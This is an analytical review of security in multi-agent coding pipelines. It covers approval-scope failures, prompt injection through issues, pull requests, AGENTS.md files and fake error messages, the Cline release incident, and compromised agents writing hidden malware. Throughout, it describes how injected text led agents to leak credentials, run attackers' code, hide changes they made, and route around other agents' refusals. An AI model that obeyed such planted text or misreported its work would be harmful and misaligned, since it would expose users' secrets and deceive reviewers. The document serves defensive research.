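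A team would still have to decide what each task needs and describe real commands in terms the broker can check. Describing commands may be especially hard for coding agents, since a single shell command can start many other programs. Dantuluri and Sundi have not connected the broker to the frameworks they examined, tested it with a live model, or released its code. They work for VotalAI, which sells a security product that the paper presents as a production system built on the same principles. Independent tests would make the case for the broker much stronger.

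### When an action exceeds its approval

A broker can enforce a grant precisely, but the grant often begins when a person approves a command in the harness. The approval may cover one command or create a standing rule that allows similar commands later. *Approval Laundering* (Wang, 2026) tested whether the harness keeps later actions within such approvals. The study is a single author's working draft, and its measurements cover only Claude Code with one model.

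Wang distinguishes a grant from a later call. The grant G records who gave the approval, which agent and session it applied to, and which tool and range of commands it covered. The call c contains the agent and session making it, the tool and the exact arguments. Wang writes D_G(c) for the condition that the call is admissible, meaning that it comes from the same agent and session and falls within the approved range. The effects of the call in the current environment σ are E(c, σ), and the effects that the grant permits are Perm_G(c). The harness exceeds the approval if it runs c without asking again and either

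¬D_G(c) or E(c, σ) ⊈ Perm_G(c).

A call can exceed its approval either because the approval doesn't cover that call, or because the call is covered but does more than the approval permits. Wang's tests involved no attacker and gave the model only ordinary tasks. But Wang deliberately built environments in which a call could exceed its approval, so the results don't show how often this happens in normal work.

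Wang tested delegation by allowing the main agent to run one harmless script, which added a line to a status file, and then prompting it to have a subagent run the script. The subagent had no grant of its own, but the harness let the script run without a new approval in 18 of 19 runs. According to Wang, Claude Code's permission check never takes into account which agent is making the call.

Whether this counts as a failure depends on what the approval was meant to cover. Wang adopts the rule that an approval for one agent does not extend to another unless the configuration allows it. Anthropic, however, documents inheritance as normal for its built-in subagents, and the user in this test had asked for the delegation, so the outcome was probably what that user wanted. The security problem is that a subagent the user had never heard of would inherit the approval too.

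Wang's test of command arguments is harder to dismiss. The grant covered one exact command, which committed changes to the repository with a fixed message. The repository had a hook, a script that runs automatically at certain points, which added every changed file to the commit. In 9 of 20 runs, the commit included a file of private notes that the approval was not meant to cover. In eight of these runs the model issued exactly the approved command, and in the ninth it added only a harmless status check.

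In ten of the other runs, the model tried a narrower command that would have committed only the intended file. The harness rejected it because its text did not exactly match the approval. The remaining run never attempted a commit. The exact-match rule therefore blocked the more careful command but allowed the one with the wider effect.

Wang's remedy is an approval token, which a separate program checks before each call. The program uses a secret key to calculate a value from the person who approved the action, the agent, the session, the tool, the arguments or approved range, and the expiry time. If a subagent tries to use the main agent's approval, the values don't match and the program refuses the call. Wang tested this by replaying the recorded calls from all but one of the experiments.

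| What differed from the approval | Runs without the token | Runs with the token |
|---|---|---|
| A subagent made the call | 18 of 19 | 0 of 19 |
| A new session used an earlier approval | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| A hook added a file to the commit | 9 of 20 | 8 of 20 |
| A test command read a file outside the approved scope | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| The command's name led to a different program | 20 of 20 | Not tested |
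| The agent tried a different tool | 0 of 19 | 0 of 19 |
| The description shown for approval omitted the affected file | 2 of 20 | 2 of 20 |

The token stopped calls from the wrong agent or session because it could compare those fields directly. The session result is less certain because Wang used an invented identifier for the earlier session rather than carrying a real approval from one session to another. The token could not stop the hook or the test command from having wider effects because the approved call had not changed. The only improvement in the hook test came from stricter matching, which rejected the run with the added status check.

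Wang also ran three live tests of delegation and three of reused sessions. The token blocked the call in all six, and none of the agents then completed its task. Wang did not test whether the token could allow legitimate delegation while blocking illegitimate delegation. A broker like Dantuluri and Sundi's might help, because it would give the subagent its own narrower token instead of letting it reuse its parent's approval, but neither paper tests that combination.

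Another weakness of the prototype, which Wang acknowledges, is that it kept its secret key in a file that the agent's user account could read. An agent that found the key could create valid tokens for itself, so a production system would need to store the key where the agent cannot access it.

### Approved commands and unchanged files

*Agent Approval Laundering* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) examines the hidden effects of approved commands more closely. One example is an installation command for Vite, a tool for building web applications. The approval record identified the command correctly and showed that it would start a process, but not that the installation would also run a script from the project and write files.

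Zhang and colleagues compared 111 approval records with what the agents' actions did, using six broad types of effect, such as writing files or using the network. Forty records omitted at least one type. When the researchers added what the command normally does, 17 records still had omissions, and when they also examined the project's configuration, 13 did. An omission doesn't mean the effect would have surprised anyone, since most developers would expect an installation command, for example, to write files.

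A policy cannot reliably enforce a rule that depends on information missing from its records. Suppose a company allows ordinary package installations but wants to refuse any that contact an unknown server. If two installations have identical records and only one contacts such a server, a policy based only on the records must treat them alike. Zhang and colleagues show that random choices cannot solve this. The policy's probabilities p(allow) and p(refuse) are the same in both cases and cannot add up to more than 1. Deciding both cases correctly every time would require both probabilities to equal 1.

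One proposed solution is to predict a command's effects from the project's files and include the prediction in the approval record before anyone decides. In a test on 17 new workflows, this reduced the number of missing effects from 10 to 3, compared with records based on the command alone. But the accompanying policy asked for another approval in 17 of the 18 planned cases, and nine of the 17 workflows that ran had no effects beyond those in the simpler record. People who see that many unnecessary requests may start approving them without much thought.

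An approval can also become outdated even if the approved file stays the same. *When the Approved File Is Unchanged* (Hossen, 2026) considers approvals that a system stores as the fingerprint of one file, such as the script that starts a release. That script usually reads other files, and a change to any of them can alter the release without changing the fingerprint.

Hossen examined 5,251 commits in 20 public repositories. Of these, 542 changed a file that the approved run would read, and 296 of the 542, or 54.6%, left the approved file itself unchanged. One repository accounted for 130 of the 296, but the share was still 43.6% excluding that repository. These commits were ordinary development work, with no attacker involved.

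To show what an attacker could do, Hossen edited local copies of two of the repositories. One edit gave a deployed service permission to write to a storage area it could previously only read. The other reduced the number of human approvals required for high-risk changes from one to zero. A check on the approved file accepted both edits. The attack needs only ordinary write access to the other files, which a coder may well have. In the export pipeline, a coder could change a deployment setting in the same pull request as the new button, and a standing approval for the release script would remain valid after the merge.

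For a single release, the team can approve one exact commit and run only that commit. A standing approval has to remain valid after later changes, so Hossen proposes tying it to every file the run is configured to read. If A(R, t) is the set of those files for task t in repository R, and S is the set the approval covers, the approval is sound when S ⊇ A(R, t) and exact when S = A(R, t). Changes to unrelated files don't invalidate an exact approval. In the repositories Hossen studied, this kind of standing approval would have needed renewal after about one commit in ten.

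Identifying the files is the difficult part. Hossen asked Codex and Claude Code to identify them for four tasks, and 59 of 62 records covered every necessary file available to the agents. But two records for a deployment omitted all 42 files describing the infrastructure. These records looked as valid as the others, and their fingerprints were correct. Hossen therefore recommends taking the list from a source that the checking program can verify, such as the deployment tool's own record, and treating an agent's list only as a proposal.

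### Harmful code within the coder's permissions

All of these remedies are limited because a coder must be able to write code, and that code may be harmful. Zou, Guo and colleagues (2026) note in *AgentKernel* that when an agent makes a permitted call to write a file, operating-system checks cannot detect that the content came from poisoned memory. They propose an operating system for agents that would track where content came from. But the whole request for the export feature came from an outsider, so a warning about its origin would apply to the sound code as well as the harmful code.

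Suppose the planted instruction works, and the coder's export function also sends users' records to the outside address. The broker allows the coder's change because it writes only to the export branch, which is within C₂. The check on Wang's token also passes, because the agent, session and tool are the right ones. A record like the one Zhang and colleagues propose would correctly show that the action writes a file. Hossen's check could require a new approval if the release reads that file, but the approver would still have to notice what the code does.

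The harm occurs after release, when the code runs with the application's permissions. The coder may never have had access to customers' records, but the application has it. If C_app is the set of actions available to the running application, then C₂ ⊆ C₁ ⊆ C₀ places no limit on C_app. The merge gives the coder's code access that nobody could have delegated to the coder directly. Checking authority again at the merge would not help, since the merge is authorised.

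Narrow permissions can still prevent some of the damage. If the coder can edit only the export module, it cannot remove an access check elsewhere or change the release script. Keeping secrets out of the build stages that run its code would protect them too. But the export module has to read customers' records and send them somewhere. A harmful version might differ from a sound one only in where it sends them, and the coder would need the same permissions to write either version.

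## How do outsiders reach the agents, and how far has that taken them?

Outsiders can reach an agent through an issue, a pull request, an instruction file written by an installed library, or a web page that a coder opens. Researchers have used each of these routes to make agents leak credentials or private code, alter a program, or run code the researchers chose.

Most of this evidence comes from demonstrations, which show that an attack can work but not how often anyone attempts it. The main exception is an unauthorised release of Cline, an AI coding tool, in February 2026, although it is still not certain that whoever published it got in through an agent.

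*GitInject* (2026), a study of prompt injection in CI/CD systems, explains that agents there make good targets because they read text from strangers, have access to private data, and can communicate with the outside world, for example by posting comments. Simon Willison calls this combination the "lethal trifecta". An agent that answers issues on a public project has to read strangers' text and post replies, so its safety depends heavily on what else it can access.

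### The Cline release of February 2026

Cline is open source and has more than five million installs. On 21 December 2025, its developers added an agent to sort the issues that people opened on GitHub. The agent was Claude, running in GitHub Actions, GitHub's service for automated jobs. Any GitHub user could start it by opening an issue, and it could run shell commands. In *Post-mortem*, Cline's own account of what followed, Rizwan (2026) concedes that this was equivalent to giving every GitHub user a shell.

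Security researcher Adnan Khan found the weakness within days. In *Clinejection*, Khan (2026) explains that the job inserted each issue's title directly into the agent's instructions. He tested this on a copy of the repository, using his own Anthropic account, and the agent ran his code in every attempt, though he doesn't say how many he made. The model was Claude Opus 4.5, so the weakness wasn't limited to older models.

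An attacker who controlled this job could read the repository and write to issues but could not change the code, and the only secret directly exposed was the key that Cline used to call Claude. The larger danger came from the build cache. In GitHub Actions, every job that runs on a repository's main branch can write to the same cache, even if the job doesn't need one. Cline's nightly job, which built and published a test version, loaded its libraries from that cache. An attacker in the issue-sorting job could replace those libraries with altered ones, and the nightly job would then run the attacker's code with access to Cline's publishing credentials.

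GitHub had recently made such a replacement easier. Nobody can overwrite an existing cache entry, but GitHub removes old entries when the cache exceeds its limit. It used to do this once a day, but according to Khan, it began removing them immediately in November 2025, so an attacker could replace the legitimate files within minutes.

Cline's job for production releases did not use the cache, but the credentials for its nightly test releases could publish production versions too. The two stores that carry Cline's editor extension tie a credential to the publisher, not to a particular extension. npm, the main registry for JavaScript packages, ties a credential to a package, and Cline used one package for both the test and production versions of its command-line tool.

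Khan reported all this to Cline on 1 January 2026 and followed up several times by email and direct message. He had received no substantive reply when he published his findings on 9 February. Cline removed the agent within 30 minutes and began replacing its credentials, but it deleted the wrong npm token and left the exposed one active. Its staff had checked an npm page that showed no active tokens, but that page did not list the exposed one. The next day, an anonymous correspondent told Khan they had working credentials for npm and one of the extension stores. Khan passed this on, and Cline replied that it had revoked every earlier token.

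At 3:26 a.m. Pacific time on 17 February, somebody used the remaining token to publish version 2.3.0 of the command-line tool. StepSecurity, which monitors npm, detected the release 14 minutes later (Likhith, 2026, *Cline Supply Chain Attack Detected*). The release stayed live for about eight hours, until Cline published a corrected version and deprecated the unauthorised one. The usual estimate of about 4,000 downloads also comes from StepSecurity. Automated systems download packages as well as people, so this isn't a count of the developers affected.

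The attack did little harm. The program itself was unchanged from the previous version, and the only addition was a script that installed OpenClaw, a legitimate open-source project, alongside it. SafeDep's *AI Agent Cline v2.3.0 Compromised* suggests that the attacker wanted to prove the attack was feasible, and notes that the same script could have installed a credential stealer.

The evidence is stronger for some of the failures than for others.

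| Boundary that failed | What Khan showed | What Cline confirms |
|---|---|---|
| Between any GitHub user and an agent with a shell | He ran code through the agent on a copy of the repository | The settings, and the weakness they created |
| Between the issue-sorting job and the nightly release job | He identified the route from the configuration and found signs of tampering in the real nightly jobs | The two jobs shared a cache, so the route was possible |
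| Between test releases and production releases | He explained how the stores and npm assign publishing rights | An exposed token published a production version |
| Between revoked credentials and working ones | He passed on the claim that some credentials still worked | Its staff deleted the wrong token |
| Between Cline's release process and npm | He had warned that stolen credentials could publish directly | npm accepted a release that Cline had not authorised |

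Nobody has publicly confirmed how the intruder obtained the token. Khan found unusual failures in Cline's nightly jobs between 31 January and 3 February, before he published anything. The failures matched the traces left by a cache-poisoning tool he had released earlier, so somebody had probably tampered with the cache. He calls the issue-sorting agent the most obvious way in, but could not establish that the intruder used it.

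Other accounts differ in how firmly they link the agent to the attack. Rizwan says an attacker could have gone through the agent and the cache. The official advisory, OSV's *GHSA-9ppg-jx86-fqw7* (2026), mentions only a compromised token, and SafeDep notes that the exact method of theft remains unconfirmed. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680* records that the intruder "reportedly" exploited both prompt injection and the cache. The attacker did make an unauthorised release and probably used an agent to prepare it, though the agent's role is unproven.

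If the intruder did use the agent, the attack bypassed most of the protections a pipeline gives its code. Cline checked every commit to its main branch from December to the day of the release and found no unauthorised ones, so reviewers had no harmful change to reject. Cline had also told Khan that production releases required a maintainer's approval, but only Cline's own release process enforced that rule, and publishing to npm required only a valid token. A team could set up its planner, coder and reviewer carefully and still be exposed through a minor agent added to save time on issues.

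Cline has removed the issue-sorting agent and stopped using caches in jobs that hold publishing credentials. It has also replaced its long-lived npm tokens with a system that links each release to a particular build and commit. Cline says any future automation of this kind will have read-only access and no shell. It searched for other unauthorised releases across all its distribution channels and found none.

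### Issue and pull-request text

Khan's demonstration concerned one project's settings. Two months later, Aonan Guan, working with Zhengyu Liu and Gavin Zhong of Johns Hopkins University, showed that the same kind of entry worked against agents that many projects use. The attack, which Guan called "Comment and Control", affected three agents that run in GitHub Actions: Claude Code Security Review, Google's Gemini CLI Action and GitHub Copilot Agent.

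In all three, text from an outsider could influence an agent that had access to the repository's credentials. SecurityWeek reports that a pull request's title alone made Claude Code Security Review run commands and reveal credentials, either as a finding in its security report or in the job's log. The researchers used issue comments to get past the Gemini agent's safeguards and obtain a complete API key, which lets its holder use a paid service as the owner.

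Claude Code Security Review is a reviewer meant to examine changes that may be dangerous, so a team cannot protect it by keeping hostile material away from it. The reviewer in the export pipeline does not need publishing credentials or keys to other services, and keeping them out of its environment would have left the attacker much less to steal.

The attacker also needed no server of their own. The attack's name plays on "command and control", the term for the channel through which an attacker directs compromised machines. Techzine's *AI agents on GitHub leak API keys via prompt injection* explains that this attack used GitHub itself as the channel. The instructions arrived as ordinary contributions, and the stolen credentials could leave as ordinary output. A firewall that let the agent connect only to GitHub would not have prevented this, because the agent has to post its results there.

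Comment and Control was a demonstration, and the researchers reported it to the three companies concerned. Claw Times, citing The Register, reports that all three paid rewards but none published an advisory or requested an entry in the CVE list, the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities. Many security teams rely on that list to learn which software they must update, so a team running an older version might not have heard of the problem unless somebody there read the press coverage or ThreatCluster's *Comment And Control Prompt Injection Credential Theft* (2026), which reproduces Guan's own post.

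GitLost, which the security company Noma disclosed in July 2026, targeted Agentic Workflows, a feature GitHub had introduced earlier that year. A team describes a task in plain text, and GitHub converts the description into an automated job that an agent carries out (SiliconANGLE, *‘GitLost’ vulnerability let GitHub’s AI workflows leak private repositories*, 2026). Noma's researchers opened an issue in a public repository, and the agent that handled it read a private repository and posted the contents in a public comment. The researchers needed no credentials for the private repository because the agent already had access to it.

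The workflow in Noma's test started when someone assigned an issue, according to InfoQ's *Indirect Prompt Injection Exploits GitHub's AI Agent to Leak Private Repository Data* (2026). The export pipeline starts the same way. People assign an issue because they want it dealt with, and they can easily do so without reading every line. A team that counts the assignment as a security check is therefore relying on someone who may not know they are making a security decision.

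SiliconANGLE describes the problem as a critical vulnerability in GitHub's feature, while Expert Insights' *Researchers Trick Misconfigured GitHub AI Agent Into Leaking a Private Repo* (2026) attributes the leak to a workflow that its owner had set up badly. Both descriptions are reasonable. The owner had let an agent that answers the public read private code, and could prevent this particular leak by removing that access. But the agent also followed a stranger's instructions, which no setting can reliably prevent. The rule that David C quotes would give an agent reading a stranger's issue only that stranger's privileges, so this agent could not have read the private repository.

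The Next Web's *‘GitLost’* reported that Noma's researchers also consider the flaw impossible to fix in code, and that GitHub had not yet documented it. Prompt injection in general can't be fixed in code, but some teams may be at less risk than this suggests. An agent with access to only one public repository can still misbehave, but it has no private code to publish. GitLost was a demonstration, and the coverage reports no theft by this route.

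By August, researchers had shown that even the companies that make these agents could configure them unsafely. Underhill (2026), in *Black Hat 2026*, reports that the security company Novee tested Claude Code, Gemini CLI and Codex in their makers' own repositories and default configurations. A single untrusted issue could start an attack. Against Claude Code, the researchers ran code on the agent's host machine, read files there and stole credentials for GitHub and Anthropic. Against Gemini CLI, they bypassed the restrictions on shell commands and again obtained credentials. This attack could have compromised the software that Google's users install.

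A harness's limits offer protection only if they cover everything they are supposed to. Novee's researchers attribute the weaknesses mainly to the harnesses' hidden assumptions about trust. Teams that copied the default configurations may have copied those assumptions too.

The companies responded more publicly this time. Anthropic released several patches and assigned the problem a CVE number. Google rated its own flaw 10.0, the maximum severity score, and changed how Gemini CLI decides what to trust when no person is present, even though the change could break existing setups. Novee's attacks were also demonstrations, though they ran on the vendors' real repositories, not copies. Teams that have not updated, or that still use similar settings, may remain exposed.

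### Instruction files

Novee's attack on Codex used AGENTS.md, a file that many projects keep to tell coding agents about the project's conventions and structure. Codex trusts this file because it normally comes from the team, but any program that can write to the project's folder can create or change it. NVIDIA had already studied a version of this problem.

NVIDIA's *Mitigating Indirect AGENTS.md Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* describes a test by the company's red team. The team wrote a small program and a malicious library for it to use, then asked Codex to change the program's greeting. During the build, the library detected that it was running in Codex's environment and wrote its own AGENTS.md. Codex followed the new file, adding a five-minute delay to the program and leaving the delay out of its description of the change.

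Codex also followed the file's instruction to add a code comment for whichever agent summarised the pull request, and the resulting summary did not mention the delay. Codex had trusted the file because of its name and location, and the summariser trusted the comment because it was in Codex's work. A reviewer who read only the summary would have had no reason for suspicion, though the delay was visible in the changed lines.

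Codex had no internet access during the test, but this made no difference. Willison's lethal trifecta describes the conditions for stealing data. An attacker who wants to alter a program doesn't need two of those conditions, private data and a connection to the outside, because the agent's job is to write code and the pipeline delivers the result.

NVIDIA reported the problem to OpenAI on 1 July 2025. OpenAI asked how much the attack added to the risk already posed by an ordinary compromised dependency, and whether a developer would see the change in the pull request. NVIDIA replied that manual review has limits and that an attacker could use AI to adapt the attack. On 19 August, OpenAI concluded that the attack did not significantly increase the existing risk and said it planned no changes. NVIDIA calls this a fair assessment, because anyone who controls a dependency can already run code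 in the project.

OpenAI's argument is strong for the case that NVIDIA tested. The malicious library was part of the finished program, so it could have caused the delay without an agent. The argument is weaker for a library that developers use only for building or testing. Such a library never reaches users, and it may run in an environment that the harness discards after the task. But if the library can redirect the coder, the attacker's change leaves that environment in a pull request. Once merged, the change stays in the project's code even after the team removes the library.

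Novee's later result weakens the argument further. According to Underhill, a writable AGENTS.md allowed an attacker's instructions to persist from one stage of an automated Codex workflow to the next. An attack that starts from an issue doesn't need a compromised dependency, so comparing the risk with that of a compromised dependency is no longer enough to judge it. OpenAI has since separated the stages in its own repository and now documents AGENTS.md as an untrusted input. Both attacks on Codex were demonstrations, but other teams whose agents share a writable folder between stages may still be vulnerable.

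For the export pipeline, this means the coder's workspace can affect the reviewer. If the reviewer starts in the folder where the coder has just installed packages and run tests, any of those packages may have changed the reviewer's instructions. NVIDIA recommends pinning each dependency to an exact version, restricting which files agents can write, and alerting on unexpected changes to configuration files. A simpler precaution would be to start the reviewer in a fresh copy of the project and load its instructions from the main branch.

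### Files, web pages and false reports

Outsiders can also reach an agent through files and web pages it is asked to read. For example, a coder might inspect an unfamiliar library before using it, or look up the format for exporting records. An experiment with groups of agents found that asking an agent to read something can easily lead to it running something, even though reading seems much safer.

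*Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code* (Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov, 2025) tested three open-source frameworks: AutoGen, CrewAI and MetaGPT. In a typical setup, a coordinating agent called an orchestrator divided the user's request among agents that could read files, browse the web, write code or run it. None of the agents was malicious, and the user made an ordinary request to look at a file or web page. The attacker controlled only the contents of that file or page.

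The attack depended on the difference between data and metadata. Data is the material the user asked for. Metadata is the information agents exchange about how the work is going, such as progress updates and error messages, and the orchestrator uses it to choose the next step. The hostile file or page imitated an error message, so that running the attacker's code appeared necessary to finish the task.

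A run of the system can be written as a sequence of actions x₁, x₂, …, xₙ. If an agent reads the hostile document at step k, a successful attack leaves the steps up to xₖ as they were and replaces the later ones, giving

x₁, …, xₖ, y₁, …, yₘ,

where the new steps include the actions that the attacker wanted. No outsider has to send a message to the agent that runs code. The orchestrator does that itself, as part of its normal work.

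The researchers used four models from 2024 and counted an attack as successful if the system ran, or would have run, a program that gives an outsider control of the machine. They varied the user's wording and the form of the false error, and ran each combination ten times. The table gives the success rates for attacks in which a web page led the agents to download a harmful file.

| Framework and configuration | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Gemini 1.5 Flash |
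|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoGen, Magentic-One | 58% | 88% | 88% | 33% |
| AutoGen, Selector | 65% | 98% | 78% | 38% |
| AutoGen, Round Robin | 73% | 100% | 73% | 60% |
| CrewAI, default | 62% | 43% | Not tested | Not tested |
| MetaGPT, Data Interpreter | 90% | 88% | 14% | 2% |

Triedman and colleagues report average attack success rates of 45% to 64% for the five configurations, a range that others often repeat. These averages don't match their results for individual models. In AutoGen's Round Robin configuration, for example, every model's rate was at least 60%, yet the stated average is 58%. They appear to have swapped AutoGen's averages for web pages and local files, and the correct averages for its three configurations would be about 67%, 70% and 77%. The attack therefore succeeded somewhat more often than reported.

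The attacks' success depended heavily on how the hostile content arrived. When a single page contained both the false error and the harmful code, AutoGen's average rates fell to between 19% and 22%. A screenshot of the page, with no extractable text, worked 27% to 36% of the time. MetaGPT almost never ran a harmful local file, but it was highly vulnerable to the web page when it used either of the OpenAI models. Keeping the user's request from later agents may have helped MetaGPT against malicious users, but it offers no protection when an agent reads the hostile text on a page halfway through the job.

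The best evidence that the hand-off itself caused harm is that systems using GPT-4o ran a harmful program in 58% to 90% of cases when a web page led them to it, but never when the user directly asked them to run the same kind of program. They explicitly refused the direct request in 72% of runs, so the model could evidently recognise a harmful request, but it failed to do so when the request looked like a step in a legitimate task. The comparison shows less for the two Gemini models, because they complied with the direct request about 40% of the time and never refused.

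Triedman and colleagues explain this as a confused deputy problem. The agent that reads the page includes the false error in its report. The orchestrator trusts the report because that agent's job is to report problems, and it passes the next step to the agent that runs code. That agent receives an instruction from its own orchestrator, with no sign that the instruction stems from a page a stranger wrote. The researchers call this laundering the attacker's request.

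Something similar could happen while the agents build the export feature. Suppose the coder reads a page about export formats and tells the planner that the build will fail without a certain package. The planner can't tell whether the coder learned this by running the build or copied it from the page. A planner is supposed to adapt when a coder reports a problem, so telling it to ignore such reports would make the pipeline much less useful.

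One agent recognising the danger did not always protect the others. In several CrewAI runs, the coding agent identified the program as malicious and wrote warnings beside the code, but reported success to the orchestrator, which then told it to run the program. In an AutoGen run, the coding agent refused to write harmful code, so the file-reading agent wrote some instead, and a third agent ran it. A refusal stops an attack only if it makes the whole system stop, and these systems worked around it instead.

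In one run, the user asked AutoGen only to describe a harmless file in a folder that also contained several attack files. After finishing the task, the agents explored the folder, found one of the attack files and ran it. An agent inspecting one part of an unfamiliar library could come across an attack in another part in the same way.

The researchers' method is a form of prompt injection, though they contrast it with the ordinary kind because three older injection texts succeeded in at most 1% of runs. The comparison mainly shows that a text designed for groups of agents works much better on them than older, generic ones. A team that tests its pipeline only with well-known injection texts could therefore wrongly conclude that the pipeline is safe.

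The exact rates are not reliable estimates for current pipelines, because the models are two years old, the frameworks were general-purpose assistants in nearly their default form, and the researchers did not test existing defences against prompt injection. Newer models may well resist these particular texts, although the model in Khan's test, which was more than a year newer than those in the experiment, ran his code every time.

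## Which agent does the most damage when it is compromised?

The damage a compromised agent can do depends mainly on what it can change and how much other agents rely on it. In the most direct experiment on software pipelines, compromised coding agents were generally more dangerous than compromised design agents. But that experiment used an older model and small programs, and its design agents had little control over the other agents. Newer studies suggest a compromised planner that assigns work can also do serious damage.

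### Malicious users and malicious agents

In *Shadows in the Code*, Wang and colleagues tried to make ChatDev, MetaGPT and AgentVerse build useful programs with hidden harmful behaviour. In one scenario, a malicious user gives a harmful request to benign agents. In the other, the user is honest but some agents are malicious, which could happen if a company combined agents from several suppliers.

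The paper's notation shows where the attacker's text goes. Let P_b be an ordinary software request and P_m the harmful instruction, which summarises the hidden task, describes it in more detail and gives some guidance on the code. A malicious user adds the instruction to the request, so the group of agents A produces the software

S = A(P_b ⊕ P_m),

where ⊕ means that one text follows the other. To compromise an agent aᵢ, the attacker adds the same instruction to the description of that agent's role:

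a′ᵢ = aᵢ ⊕ P_m.

The user then submits only P_b, and the group A′, which includes the compromised agents, produces S = A′(P_b).

A compromised agent in this experiment therefore has altered instructions but the same model and permissions. An attacker needs more access to alter those instructions than to open an issue, but an outsider who can change an instruction file such as AGENTS.md may be able to do nearly the same thing.

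The study paired each of 40 ordinary software tasks, one from each category of a larger collection, with each of 12 harmful behaviours, making 480 test cases. The behaviours came from five kinds of malware: trojans, spyware, adware, ransomware and viruses. For example, the agents might build a body-mass calculator that also sends whatever the user types to an attacker.

GPT-4o read the code of each finished program and counted the attack as successful if the program could carry out the harmful behaviour. Human evaluators checked 407 programs and agreed with GPT-4o 86% of the time on average, with a range of 76% to 97% depending on the behaviour. All 407 programs came from ChatDev in the malicious-user scenario, so nobody checked GPT-4o's judgements on the other frameworks or on compromised agents. Errors of this size could easily explain small differences between results, but probably not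 the largest ones.

### Success rates in the three frameworks

| Framework | Malicious user | Compromised agents |
|---|---|---|
| ChatDev | 93% | 71% |
| MetaGPT | 45% | 84% |
| AgentVerse | 71% | 45% |

The two columns are not directly comparable. The researchers compromised agents in seven combinations of stages, and the right-hand column gives only the most successful combination for each framework. Its figures are therefore closer to a worst case than to the result of compromising an agent at random.

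The attacks did not noticeably reduce the quality of the programs, so a user who ran one would have had little reason to suspect an attack. More than half of the attacks succeeded even when the harmful instruction gave only a short summary of the hidden task.

According to Wang and colleagues, the malicious-user results depend on which agents see the request. They attribute AgentVerse's resistance to compromised agents to its group discussions, which prevent a malicious agent from controlling a whole stage of development alone.

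Both explanations are plausible, but the experiment did not isolate either one. The frameworks also differ in their roles, their instructions and the number of steps they take. AgentVerse wasn't designed for software development, so the researchers had to modify it to save code and to judge when a program was finished. A better test would change only who receives the request, or only whether the agents discuss their work.

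MetaGPT's results are still a useful warning for the export pipeline because, in both, only the first agent sees the request. Attacks on MetaGPT had the lowest success rate when the user was malicious, but the highest when the agents were compromised. Hiding the request from the coder does not help if the coder's own instructions are malicious.

### Design, coding and testing

Wang and colleagues compromised design, coding and testing agents, separately and in combination. When they compromised a single stage, attacks through coding agents succeeded most often in MetaGPT and AgentVerse. In ChatDev, attacks through testing agents succeeded most often, and those through design agents almost never did.

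The researchers conclude that compromise at a later stage (coding or testing) is substantially more dangerous in all three frameworks. This is a little too broad, because compromised testing agents in AgentVerse were about as successful as compromised design agents.

A simpler explanation is that the most dangerous agents are those that can change the final code. ChatDev's testing stage includes a programmer, so compromising that stage also compromises an agent that writes code. This agent works near the end, so few later agents might remove what it adds. A compromised designer relies on the coding and testing agents to implement the harmful behaviour, and any of them might leave it out or refuse to write it.

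In the export pipeline, the coder can add the outside address to the code directly. The integration agent may be even better placed to do this, because it can write new code when it resolves a conflict, after the reviewer has approved the change. Wang and colleagues did not test an integration agent, but its position resembles that of the programmer late in ChatDev's pipeline.

Compromising every agent was not the most effective attack in any of the frameworks. In ChatDev, compromising the coding and testing agents together worked less well than compromising the testing agents alone. The researchers suggest that testing agents retain the output of earlier stages, and that a build-up of harmful material triggers the model's safety training. They also think agents with conflicting tasks hesitate between serving the user and carrying out the hidden instruction.

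They did not test these explanations, but the result matters for defence because an attacker doesn't need to control most of the pipeline, and trying to do so may make the attack easier to notice. A team should therefore not assume that a majority of sound agents will outweigh one compromised coder.

### Older models and small programs

The main results of Wang and colleagues' March 2026 study all come from GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024. They tested 12 other models, but only in ChatDev and only with a malicious user, so the comparison of stages comes only from GPT-4o-mini.

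The table shows some of the results for different models. The last column is what remains after subtracting the other two from 100%.

| Model | Attack succeeded | Agents refused or wrote harmless software | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 92.9% | 1.7% | 5.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 87.5% | 8.3% | 4.2% |
| o3 | 81.1% | 10.9% | 8.0% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 78.3% | 11.7% | 10.0% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 62.9% | 4.8% | 32.3% |
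| Llama 3.1 8B | 42.3% | 9.6% | 48.1% |

The researchers conclude that more advanced models are usually more vulnerable. But an attack counts as successful only if the harmful code would work, and weaker models are worse at writing working code. Llama 3.1 8B had the lowest success rate, yet it refused or wrote harmless software in fewer than 10% of cases. In most of its other failures, it probably wrote harmful code that didn't work, so its low score is better evidence of poor programming than of safety.

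The agents also built small programs from short descriptions, and did not change an existing repository, merge code or release anything. A hidden keylogger in a calculator is easier to recognise as harmful than a subtle flaw in a large application. The success rates are therefore weak evidence of how often an attack would reach released software. The ranking of the stages is more useful, since an agent's ability to change the final code would matter in a real repository too.

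### A defence made of instructions

Wang and colleagues also tested a defence that consisted only of instructing agents not to write software that sends private information elsewhere, downloads unrelated files, displays unrelated advertisements, copies itself or deletes files to extort the user. They added these instructions to the agents' role descriptions to defend against malicious users, and to the user's request to defend against compromised agents.

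The paper describes the reductions in attack success as percentages, but they only make sense as percentage points. ChatDev's rejection rate against malicious users was 1.7% without the defence and "increased by 72%" with it. A relative increase would have brought it to only about 3%, even though the attack's success rate had fallen sharply. An increase of 72 percentage points brings it to about 74%, which fits the fall in successful attacks. Subtracting the reported reductions gives these results:

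| Framework | Malicious user, before and after | Compromised agents, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| ChatDev | 93% → 20% | 71% → 26% |
| MetaGPT | 45% → 5% | 84% → 77% |
| AgentVerse | 71% → 22% | 45% → 3% |

The researchers conclude that the defence works less well against compromised agents because a user struggles to control malicious agents from outside. That conclusion depends heavily on MetaGPT, where the defence made almost no difference. In AgentVerse, the defence prevented a larger share of attacks by compromised agents than of attacks by malicious users.

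A likely explanation is that only MetaGPT's first agent receives the user's request, so the rules in that request never reach a compromised coder directly. This arrangement keeps both a malicious user's instruction and an honest user's warning from later agents. In ChatDev and AgentVerse, every agent receives the warning.

The comparison between the scenarios is also uneven. For malicious users, the researchers tried the rules on different combinations of agents and reported the best result, whereas for compromised agents they tested the rules on the most successful attack. In the malicious-user tests, protecting only the most important stage (design in MetaGPT, testing in ChatDev and coding in AgentVerse) worked nearly as well as protecting every agent.

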